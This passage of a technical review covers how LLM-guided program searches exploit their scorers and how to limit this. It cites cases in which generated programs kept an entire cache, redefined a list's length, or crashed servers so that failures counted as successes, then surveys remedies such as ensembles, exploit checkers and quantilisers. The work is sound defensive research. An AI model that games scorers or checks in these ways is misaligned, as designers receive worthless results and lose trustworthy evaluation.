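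The top 20% of an island with five programs is a single program, so an exploit that outscores the other four immediately becomes the parent of 70% of new programs on its island. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five edits preserve the exploit, that every exploit outscores every valid program, and that each new exploit replaces the worst valid program.

| Population | New programs until exploits fill it |
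|---|---|
| One population of 25 | about 50 |
| Five islands of five, the exploit's own island | about 30 |
| Five islands of five, all islands | about 80 to 130 |

Islands delay the takeover here but do not prevent it. The exploit takes over its own small island quickly because it has only four competitors there. It reaches the other islands only through migration, but two migrations are enough to reach every island in a ring of five. Less frequent migration would preserve the valid programs for longer, but it would also slow the spread of real improvements, because the search has no way to distinguish them from exploits.

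An exploit can also spread through prompts. In the same study, OpenEvolve's prompts show the three highest-scoring programs and two others chosen for diversity alongside the parent. Once three programs use the exploit, they can take all three top places, so the language model may copy it even when editing a valid parent.

A MAP-Elites archive that groups programs by length gives valid programs more protection, because a short program that exploits the scorer cannot displace a long valid one. But language models often change a program's length, so the exploit may spread from one length group to another.

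In an earlier example, tournament selection kept a narrow false peak to about 10% of the population, because nearly all altered offspring fell off the peak. An exploit that survives four edits in five loses far fewer offspring, so with the same tournaments of three, its share would level off at about 79%.

A study of memory management in language models gives some evidence that islands may help only a little. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules that discard most of the cache while keeping the model's answers accurate.

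Two of Poudel and colleagues' runs, with 9 and 12 islands, produced rules that scored 95.6 on a test of long prompts, compared with 95.7 for the full cache, although the rules were supposed to discard 88% of it. A mutation had deleted the few characters of code that select the most important entries from a sorted list, so both rules kept the entire cache. The scorer measured the accuracy of the answers but did not check how much of the cache remained. When they restored the missing code, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0, both below the 70.6 of the best existing method they tested.

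In another run with 12 islands, a genuine rule became the best program at iteration 1,073 with a score of 90.7. At iteration 1,264, a program that again kept the whole cache replaced it with a score of 95.6, and the search did not retain the genuine rule. The deleted code was in a part of the program marked as not to be edited, but OpenEvolve neither mentioned the markers in its default prompt nor enforced them. Poudel and colleagues then made the scorer reject any output of the wrong length.

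In this case, an exploit displaced a real improvement despite the many islands. However, this was a single run, and the published account tracks only the best program, so it does not show how quickly the exploit spread through the population.

### The same exploit in a hill-climber

Oved and colleagues did not test a hill-climber, so a comparison has to rely on the selection rules. Hill Sampling has only one parent at a time, so the schedule with three transactions would take over as soon as an edit produced it.

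The climber would then be stuck on the exploit, because a complete schedule would need a makespan of 46 or less to replace it, and the best that the three evolutionary strategies found was 227. A population search would continue to edit some valid programs for a while, but it would report the same exploit as its best result. Both searches would keep the exploit because of elitism.

Comma selection, which let the search escape overrated strings in the OneMax models, would probably not help here. The search could leave the exploit only if every copy lost it in the same round. With ten copies, and again assuming that four edits in five preserve the exploit, that happens about once in ten million rounds.

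Because of the scheduling fault, dropping a single transaction can shorten the makespan a little, and dropping more can shorten it further. A hill-climber that makes only small edits could therefore reach the extreme program step by step. OpenEvolve's program with 255 transactions may be an early point on such a path, although the study does not trace the program's ancestry.

It is unclear which method would find the exploit first. A population explores more lines of descent, while a climber uses its whole budget on edits to one program, which may or may not be near the exploit. If the designer keeps a log, recovery should be simpler with the climber, because the climber's parents form a single chain. The designer can fix the scorer, return to the last valid parent and continue.

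### Reports from AlphaEvolve users

The scheduling and cache exploits came from research prototypes, but people who use AlphaEvolve for their own work run into similar problems. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Their paper, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describes exploits as a frequent failure.

One user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. This exploit did not require editing the scoring function, which AlphaEvolve cannot do. If a scorer counts the points in a solution by taking the length of a list, a program can return a list that gives a false length.

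Before each experiment, a second language model checked the set-up for known weaknesses. Users found this helpful, but new exploits still commonly appeared during the search. Many users therefore began with short trial runs, inspected the results and corrected the scorer before starting a longer one. The evidence comes from interviews, messages and usage logs. Bäuerle and colleagues do not say how many experiments produced an exploit or how often the check prevented one.

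In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) encountered both an exploit and ordinary noise when they used AlphaEvolve to improve probes. These probes are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from a standard design and tried about 2,500 designs.

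The validation error, which the search was minimising, fell sharply early in the run. Kramár and colleagues put this down to "climbing randomness". Probes start training from random weights, so the search had partly selected lucky training runs instead of better designs. To reduce this effect, they trained each design several times and used all the results in its score.

Part of the improvement was still real. On separate test data, the error fell from 3.53% for the original design to 2.53% for the final one, a smaller gain than the validation curve had suggested. Some of the shortfall may have another cause, since the test data deliberately included kinds of prompt missing from the validation data. The study does not separate the two effects.

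The exploit appeared when the same team used AlphaEvolve to write prompts that test the model's defences. Some prompts grew so long that they crashed the servers, and the scorer counted the missing answers as successful attacks. Kramár and colleagues changed the scorer to count missing answers as failures.

### Vesper's check before a program becomes a parent

These teams changed a scorer after they found an exploit. Ishibashi and colleagues instead built a check into the search in their system, Vesper. A coding agent edits a parent program, and the scorer evaluates the result. A second agent then reads the new program and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Programs it flags as exploits cannot become parents.

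They tested the check on circle packing with 26 circles, using two runs per setting and 40 million tokens per run. The language model GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini did all the checking.

| Model that writes the programs | Access to a record of past attempts | Programs flagged | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
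| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without the check, the highest raw scores with GPT-5.2-Codex exceeded ten billion, and the designer would have received a worthless program as the winner. Ishibashi and colleagues afterwards removed all scores above 3 from the figures in the last column.

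They argue that an exploit can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search effectively meaningless. These results do not support that. The best valid score was never higher with the check, although the study's text claims an advantage for the stronger model. The study does not report whether the unchecked searches found their best valid programs before an exploit took over or whether valid programs kept improving alongside it.

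The check also uses part of the budget. When GPT-5.2-Codex had no access to past attempts, it wrote an average of 338 programs per run with the check and 452 without it. Having fewer programs may explain some of the lower scores, but with only two runs per setting, chance could explain them too.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. However, they compared only two models on one problem, and the weaker model checked its own programs, so it could have missed some exploits. The weaker model's unchecked runs produced no impossible scores, which at least rules out the most obvious exploits.

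The study does not measure how often the checker misses an exploit or rejects a valid program. Even the best score that passed the check, 2.63599, is slightly above the record of 2.635983 that Hill Sampling reached. The difference may come from small overlaps between circles that the scorer tolerates, which an agent reading the code could easily overlook.

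## Ways to limit exploitation of the proxy

A check like Vesper's stops only the exploits that the checker recognises. Other methods work without identifying a particular fault, but each addresses only some kinds of error.

### Rescoring the candidates that are hardest to rank

Plain averaging scores a hopeless candidate as many times as one that might win. Racing methods avoid this by scoring all candidates repeatedly and dropping each one as soon as its average is clearly below the leader's. *LUCIE* (Lecarpentier, Templier and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to elitism, where a search has to keep the best μ of n candidates when each score has fresh noise.

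1. Score each new candidate once. Survivors from earlier rounds keep their old scores.
2. Place the μ candidates with the highest averages in a provisional elite.
3. Give each candidate a confidence interval around its average.
4. Rescore the elite member with the lowest lower limit and the outsider with the highest upper limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outsider's upper limit is less than ε above the elite member's lower limit.

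For scores between 0 and 1, the interval extends on each side of the average by

√[ln(1.78·n·t⁴·u²/δ)/(2u)],

where u is the number of scores the candidate has received and t the number of rescoring steps in this round. When the procedure stops, every member of the elite is at most ε worse than the true μth-best candidate, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The guarantee requires about 12,000 scores of each candidate when two candidates' averages differ by a tenth of the range of scores, with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0. In tests on bit strings with 6 parents and 18 offspring, Lecarpentier and colleagues therefore stopped each round at 120 evaluations. This gives up the guarantee but keeps the rule for choosing which candidate to score next.

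The LUCIE experiments used OneMax and LeadingOnes with 10 bits and added uniform noise of up to twice the highest true value. Without noise, an algorithm that scored each candidate once per round was fastest. With noise, LUCIE learned faster than both that algorithm and one that took ten scores per candidate. There are only 1,024 strings of 10 bits, so the experiment tests selection better than it tests search. LUCIE also did well at training small neural networks for three simulated control tasks under heavy noise.

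Adaptive rescoring does not reduce frozen error, and can waste evaluations when it is present. LUCIE's intervals depend on how many scores a candidate has, not on how much those scores vary, so LUCIE will keep rescoring two candidates with similar scores even if the scores never change. Adaptive rescoring saves the most evaluations in a population, where many candidates are clearly too weak to be selected. A hill-climber compares only two candidates, so it can save evaluations only by stopping early when one is clearly better.

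### Choosing the final winner

At the end of a noisy search, the designer has to pick one candidate. *On Selecting the Best Individual in Noisy Environments* (Jaśkowski and Kotłowski, 2008) compares ways of dividing a fixed number of evaluations among the final candidates.

One way to limit exploitation is to choose the winner by a knockout tournament. With 64 finalists and 6,400 scores to divide among them, an equal split gives each finalist 100. The tournament instead scores every finalist 50 times, drops the worse half, scores the rest another 50 times, and repeats until one is left. The last two are scored 300 times each.

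Their best practical method, candidate selection, squares the gap between each finalist's average and the leader's, then multiplies it by the number of scores the finalist has received. For the leader, it uses the gap to the runner-up. The finalist with the smallest result gets the next score. If the leader averages 7.0, a finalist averaging 6.0 over four scores has a result of 4, and one averaging 6.5 over twenty has a result of 5. The first is further behind but is chosen ahead of the second because its average is less certain.

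In simulations where true values had a standard deviation of 1, candidate selection had 8,192 scores to work with. The table shows how many times as many scores equal treatment needed to find winners of the same average quality.

| Standard deviation of noise | 64 finalists | 512 finalists | 4,096 finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 36.4 | 171 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 23.8 | 122.5 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 7.5 |

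Using too many finalists can produce a worse winner. With a noise level of 8, candidate selection found a better winner among 512 finalists than among 1,024, because the larger group used up too many scores on initial evaluations.

The designer then needs new scores to measure how good the winner is. This way of choosing among finalists suits population search, which ends with many of them. It also works for hill-climbing if the designer has kept a log of the climber's parents.

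True evaluations of the finalists can correct frozen error, which new proxy scores cannot do. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates with a frozen error of standard deviation 2, the highest-scoring candidate had an average true value of 1.45. If experts measure the 20 highest-scoring candidates exactly and pick the best, the average true value of their pick is about 2.8. This works because the 20 candidates have different errors. If all 20 are overlong answers that the scorer overrates, the experts can only pick the best of a poor group.

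### Ensembles of learned scorers

An ensemble scores each candidate with several models and combines the results. A pessimistic rule lowers the combined score when the models disagree, for example by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table shows three invented answers.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance | True value |
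|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 4 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Q | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| R | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks P above Q because Model 1 overrates P, while both pessimistic rules rank Q above P. Every model overrates R, and all three rules rank it above both P and Q.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules in 2023 with the gold-model design. They trained five proxies on the same 46,000 prompts, varying only the random seed, and in some experiments reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. They then chose the best of up to 12,500 answers. With proxies of 44 million parameters, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than an average single proxy's when the labels were correct, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter were reversed. Taking the mean of the proxies'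 scores led to overoptimisation when labels were reversed, but neither pessimistic rule showed any in either case.

Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered its performance. Going from three to four models helped noticeably, but a fifth added little.

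These results came from a synthetic setting. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human judgements and were less optimistic. They compared ensembles built from five separately pretrained language models with ensembles built from a single pretrained model, fine-tuned five times with different seeds. On a summarisation task with 3-billion-parameter reward models, best-of-n summaries beat the starting model's 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model.

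Even the separately pretrained models shared faults. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of a chat assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In the summarisation task, outputs doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near familiar data, but that far from it, all their members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

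Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much such agreement costs. If each of J models has an error of variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the mean score has an error variance of

σ²·[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

This equals the variance for J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. In one of their audits, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, so ρ was about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

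They also prove that the designer cannot use the models' scores alone to detect an error common to all of them, and so needs a measurement from outside the ensemble. Such measurements can require a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers to mathematics questions, Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the error was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

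The evidence for pessimism over plain averaging is also mixed. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did as well as any other rule, or nearly as well. In Afrin and Shihab's test, five models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions, and no rule clearly beat the mean. Using the mean selected a right answer for 10% of the questions, although about 37% had one among the 32. The language model that wrote the answers was very weak, so this test is weak evidence about stronger ones. Pessimism probably helped more in Coste and colleagues' experiments because the wrong labels made their models disagree more from the start.

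The lowest-score rule can also fail because reward models trained on comparisons learn only differences between answers to the same question. Each model may add its own constant to all its scores for that question, so the lowest score may simply come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected this by pulling each pair's scores towards zero during training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies a worst-case rule to the implicit rewards in DPO and adjusts each model's rewards for the question before comparing them.

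*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for using a single model to predict a distribution of rewards, then applying a general principle to that distribution to determine the penalty. Under one such principle, an adversary may change the predicted distribution but loses τ for each nat of KL divergence from the original. If the prediction is normal with mean m and variance s², the worst case is m − s²/(2τ), which has the same form as the variance penalty.

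Training and scoring with an ensemble takes several times as much compute as with a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as putting several output layers on one shared network or averaging the parameters of several models into one. These designs share more of the network, so they may also share more errors.

An ensemble can correct an error only if its models do not all share it. If only one model scores long answers too highly, the others' scores can offset the error, even though it affects many similar candidates. If all the models score the same answer, the ensemble does not remove fresh noise in that answer. Ensembles work with both hill-climbing and population search, but a long climb has more chances to find errors that all the models share.

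### Retraining the proxy on true evaluations

Surrogate-assisted evolution corrects the proxy during the search. The designer fits a model to candidates whose true values are known and runs the search on it for a while. The designer then measures some of the new candidates on the true objective and refits the model with the results included.

This is especially effective against shared error, because one correction applies to many candidates. In the earlier 100-bit example, where a 1 at any of 20 unknown positions subtracts 5 points, the string of all ones has a true score of −20. The designer can measure the true scores of the 100 strings with a single zero. A string scores −15 if the zero is at one of those 20 positions and −21 otherwise. After these 101 true evaluations, a model that adds up the effects of the bits is exact, and a search on it can reach the true optimum of 80.

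If the proxy's errors on different strings are unrelated, a true evaluation of one string corrects only that string's score. The search then moves to the next overrated string, and there are too many to measure.

The model also has to be able to represent the true objective. In the other 100-bit example, the penalty began only after the twelfth 1 at the special positions, and no model that simply adds up the bits can learn this. Lecarpentier and colleagues add that some types of surrogate take a lot of computation to fit, and surrogates are hard to use when the candidates are large neural networks.

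Retraining suits population search because the model can learn from varied candidates how different features affect quality, and the designer can measure many candidates in parallel. A hill climber's measurements lie along one path, so the model may remain wrong everywhere else. If the scorer uses fixed rules, the designer can correct the faulty rule instead, as Poudel and colleagues did when they made their scorer reject caches of the wrong length.

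### Conservative models for a fixed dataset

Sometimes the designer has only old records and cannot measure anything new. A conservative model gives lower scores to candidates unlike those in the records, so the search is less likely to select them.

Suppose the records contain answers of up to 300 words, and quality rises by one point per 100 words. An ordinary model may extend this trend and predict 10 points for a 1,000-word answer. A conservative model that subtracts two points for every 100 words beyond 300 gives that answer −4 points, and the search stops at 300 words. The designer loses a little quality if 400 words would have been better.

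*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a related penalty for best-of-n sampling, based on random network distillation. One network learns to reproduce another's outputs on familiar data, and its errors on a new answer indicate how unfamiliar that answer is. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, these errors can be large even where all the reward models make the same mistake. The paper proves that the penalty improves on ordinary best-of-n, but only in a simplified model.

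Neither method helps with errors inside the familiar region. If the records overrate long answers, a conservative model will too. Conservatism also does not remove fresh noise and does little about unrelated errors among ordinary candidates. It is most useful for hill-climbing and other step-by-step searches, which can move far from the data.

Conservative training, which keeps a language model close to its starting point while it learns from fixed data, may not make later training safer, though developers often assume it does. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that it made later reward hacking worse in reasoning models. The paper attributes this to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from.

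### Stopping early on an independent scorer

If the true value rises and then falls during the search, the designer can stop near the peak. The designer checks the current best candidate at intervals with an independent scorer, and keeps the candidate from before these scores began to fall. The search itself must not use these scores to select candidates, or it would start to exploit the independent scorer's errors too.

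Picking the best of 20 checkpoints also selects for noise, but only mildly. If all 20 were equally good and the independent scores had a standard error of 0.1, the highest score would be only about 0.19 too high on average.

Finding a truly independent scorer is harder. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their reinforcement learning runs with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. The PaLM 2 scores showed more reward hacking, so a designer who relied on the larger reward model could have stopped too late. Even scorers from different model families may put the peak in different places. Afrin and Shihab found that the rankings from two such scorers correlated at 0.42 on mathematics questions but −0.21 on open-ended ones.

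Early stopping limits the harm from a shared error but does not correct the error. In the 100-bit example where the penalty begins after the twelfth special 1, stopping at the peak avoids a loss of about 18 points. However, the best string is worth 92, and the search was not moving towards it at any point.

Stopping early also does little for a climber stuck on an independent frozen error, because the climber has already stopped improving. Early stopping suits hill-climbing under shared error, since the designer can easily return to an earlier parent. In a population, the designer has to save the leading candidates regularly to do the same.

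### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits selection without a second scorer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises this proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor in *New paper* (2015). The designer chooses a trusted base distribution γ, such as the instructions that experienced staff would write. The quantiliser ranks candidates from γ by their proxy scores and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

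Let c(x) be the harm that candidate x would do, which is zero or more. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property on which the guarantee rests. A candidate in the top fraction has a probability of γ(x)/q of being picked, and any other candidate has a probability of zero. (A candidate on the boundary may fall in between.) The probability Q(x) of picking x is therefore never more than γ(x)/q, and the expected harm is

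E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ [γ(x)/q]·c(x) = E_γ[c]/q.

With q = 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times the base level. If one instruction in a million from the base distribution would leak confidential data, the quantiliser picks one with probability at most one in 10,000. The probability reaches this limit only if all the harmful instructions are in the top 1%.

The bound holds for every kind of error in the proxy, including shared error, because it does not depend on why a harmful candidate scores highly. Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, since it picks any candidate x with probability at most n·γ(x), but this bound weakens with every extra draw. A quantiliser can draw 100,000 candidates and pick at random from the best 1,000 without exceeding the factor of 100.

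In the earlier example, where quality equals the score rank but the top 1% of answers are worthless, best-of-n never averages more than about 0.81. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 averages 0.85 however many answers it draws, but with q = 0.01 it picks only worthless answers. The right q therefore depends on the size of the faulty region, which the designer doesn't know.

When the proxy is exact, picking at random from the top 1% of candidates gives a worse average result than picking the best one. Among 1,000 normally distributed candidates, the best averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while a random pick from the top 1% averages 2.67. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes methods that optimise "less strongly" as unlikely to be cost-effective, because they restrict good plans along with bad ones.

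The guarantee also weakens quickly over many rounds. If each round picks from the top tenth and its result determines the base distribution for the next, the bound grows tenfold each round. After ten rounds, it is ten billion times the base level, which is no protection. A quantiliser therefore suits a single selection from a large sample, but not hill-climbing or repeated evolution.

Carey also considers a proxy that may overrate candidates but never underrates them, and that overrates those in the base distribution by at most k points on average. On average, the true value of the quantiliser's pick is then at most k/q points below its proxy score, or 5 points for k = 0.05 and q = 0.01. If the proxy also underrates some candidates without limit, the two kinds of error can cancel in the base average, and the top 1% may be overrated by any amount.

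Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, with recordings of human play as the base distribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three. In a pinball game, it trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points. The quantilisers did better than reinforcement learning on every task, but only one, with q = 0.01 on a hopping robot, clearly beat imitation of the recordings. On the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. They had little data to learn from, since 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

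The designer also needs a base distribution that is already safe, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where one would come from. For language models, the natural choice is the starting model, because people can check its ordinary answers. A KL penalty also keeps a search close to the starting model, but it does not limit harm in the same way when the proxy's errors have heavy tails.

### Which remedy treats which error

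| Remedy | Fresh noise | Independent frozen error | Shared error | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive rescoring | reduces it | no effect | no effect | populations |
| New proxy scores for the finalists | reduces it | no effect | no effect | populations |
| True evaluations of the finalists | corrects the final choice | corrects the final choice | helps only if the finalists differ in it | populations, or a climber with a log |
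| Scorer ensemble | little effect if all models score the same sample | reduces the part that differs between models | reduces the part that differs between models | either, especially a single selection |
| Retraining on true evaluations | reduces it if the data are plentiful | corrects one candidate at a time | corrects it if the model can represent it | populations |
| Conservative model | no effect | little effect | limits it outside the data | hill-climbers |
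| Early stopping | no effect | little effect | limits the loss | hill-climbers |
| Quantiliser | limits expected harm | limits expected harm | limits expected harm | a single selection from a large sample |
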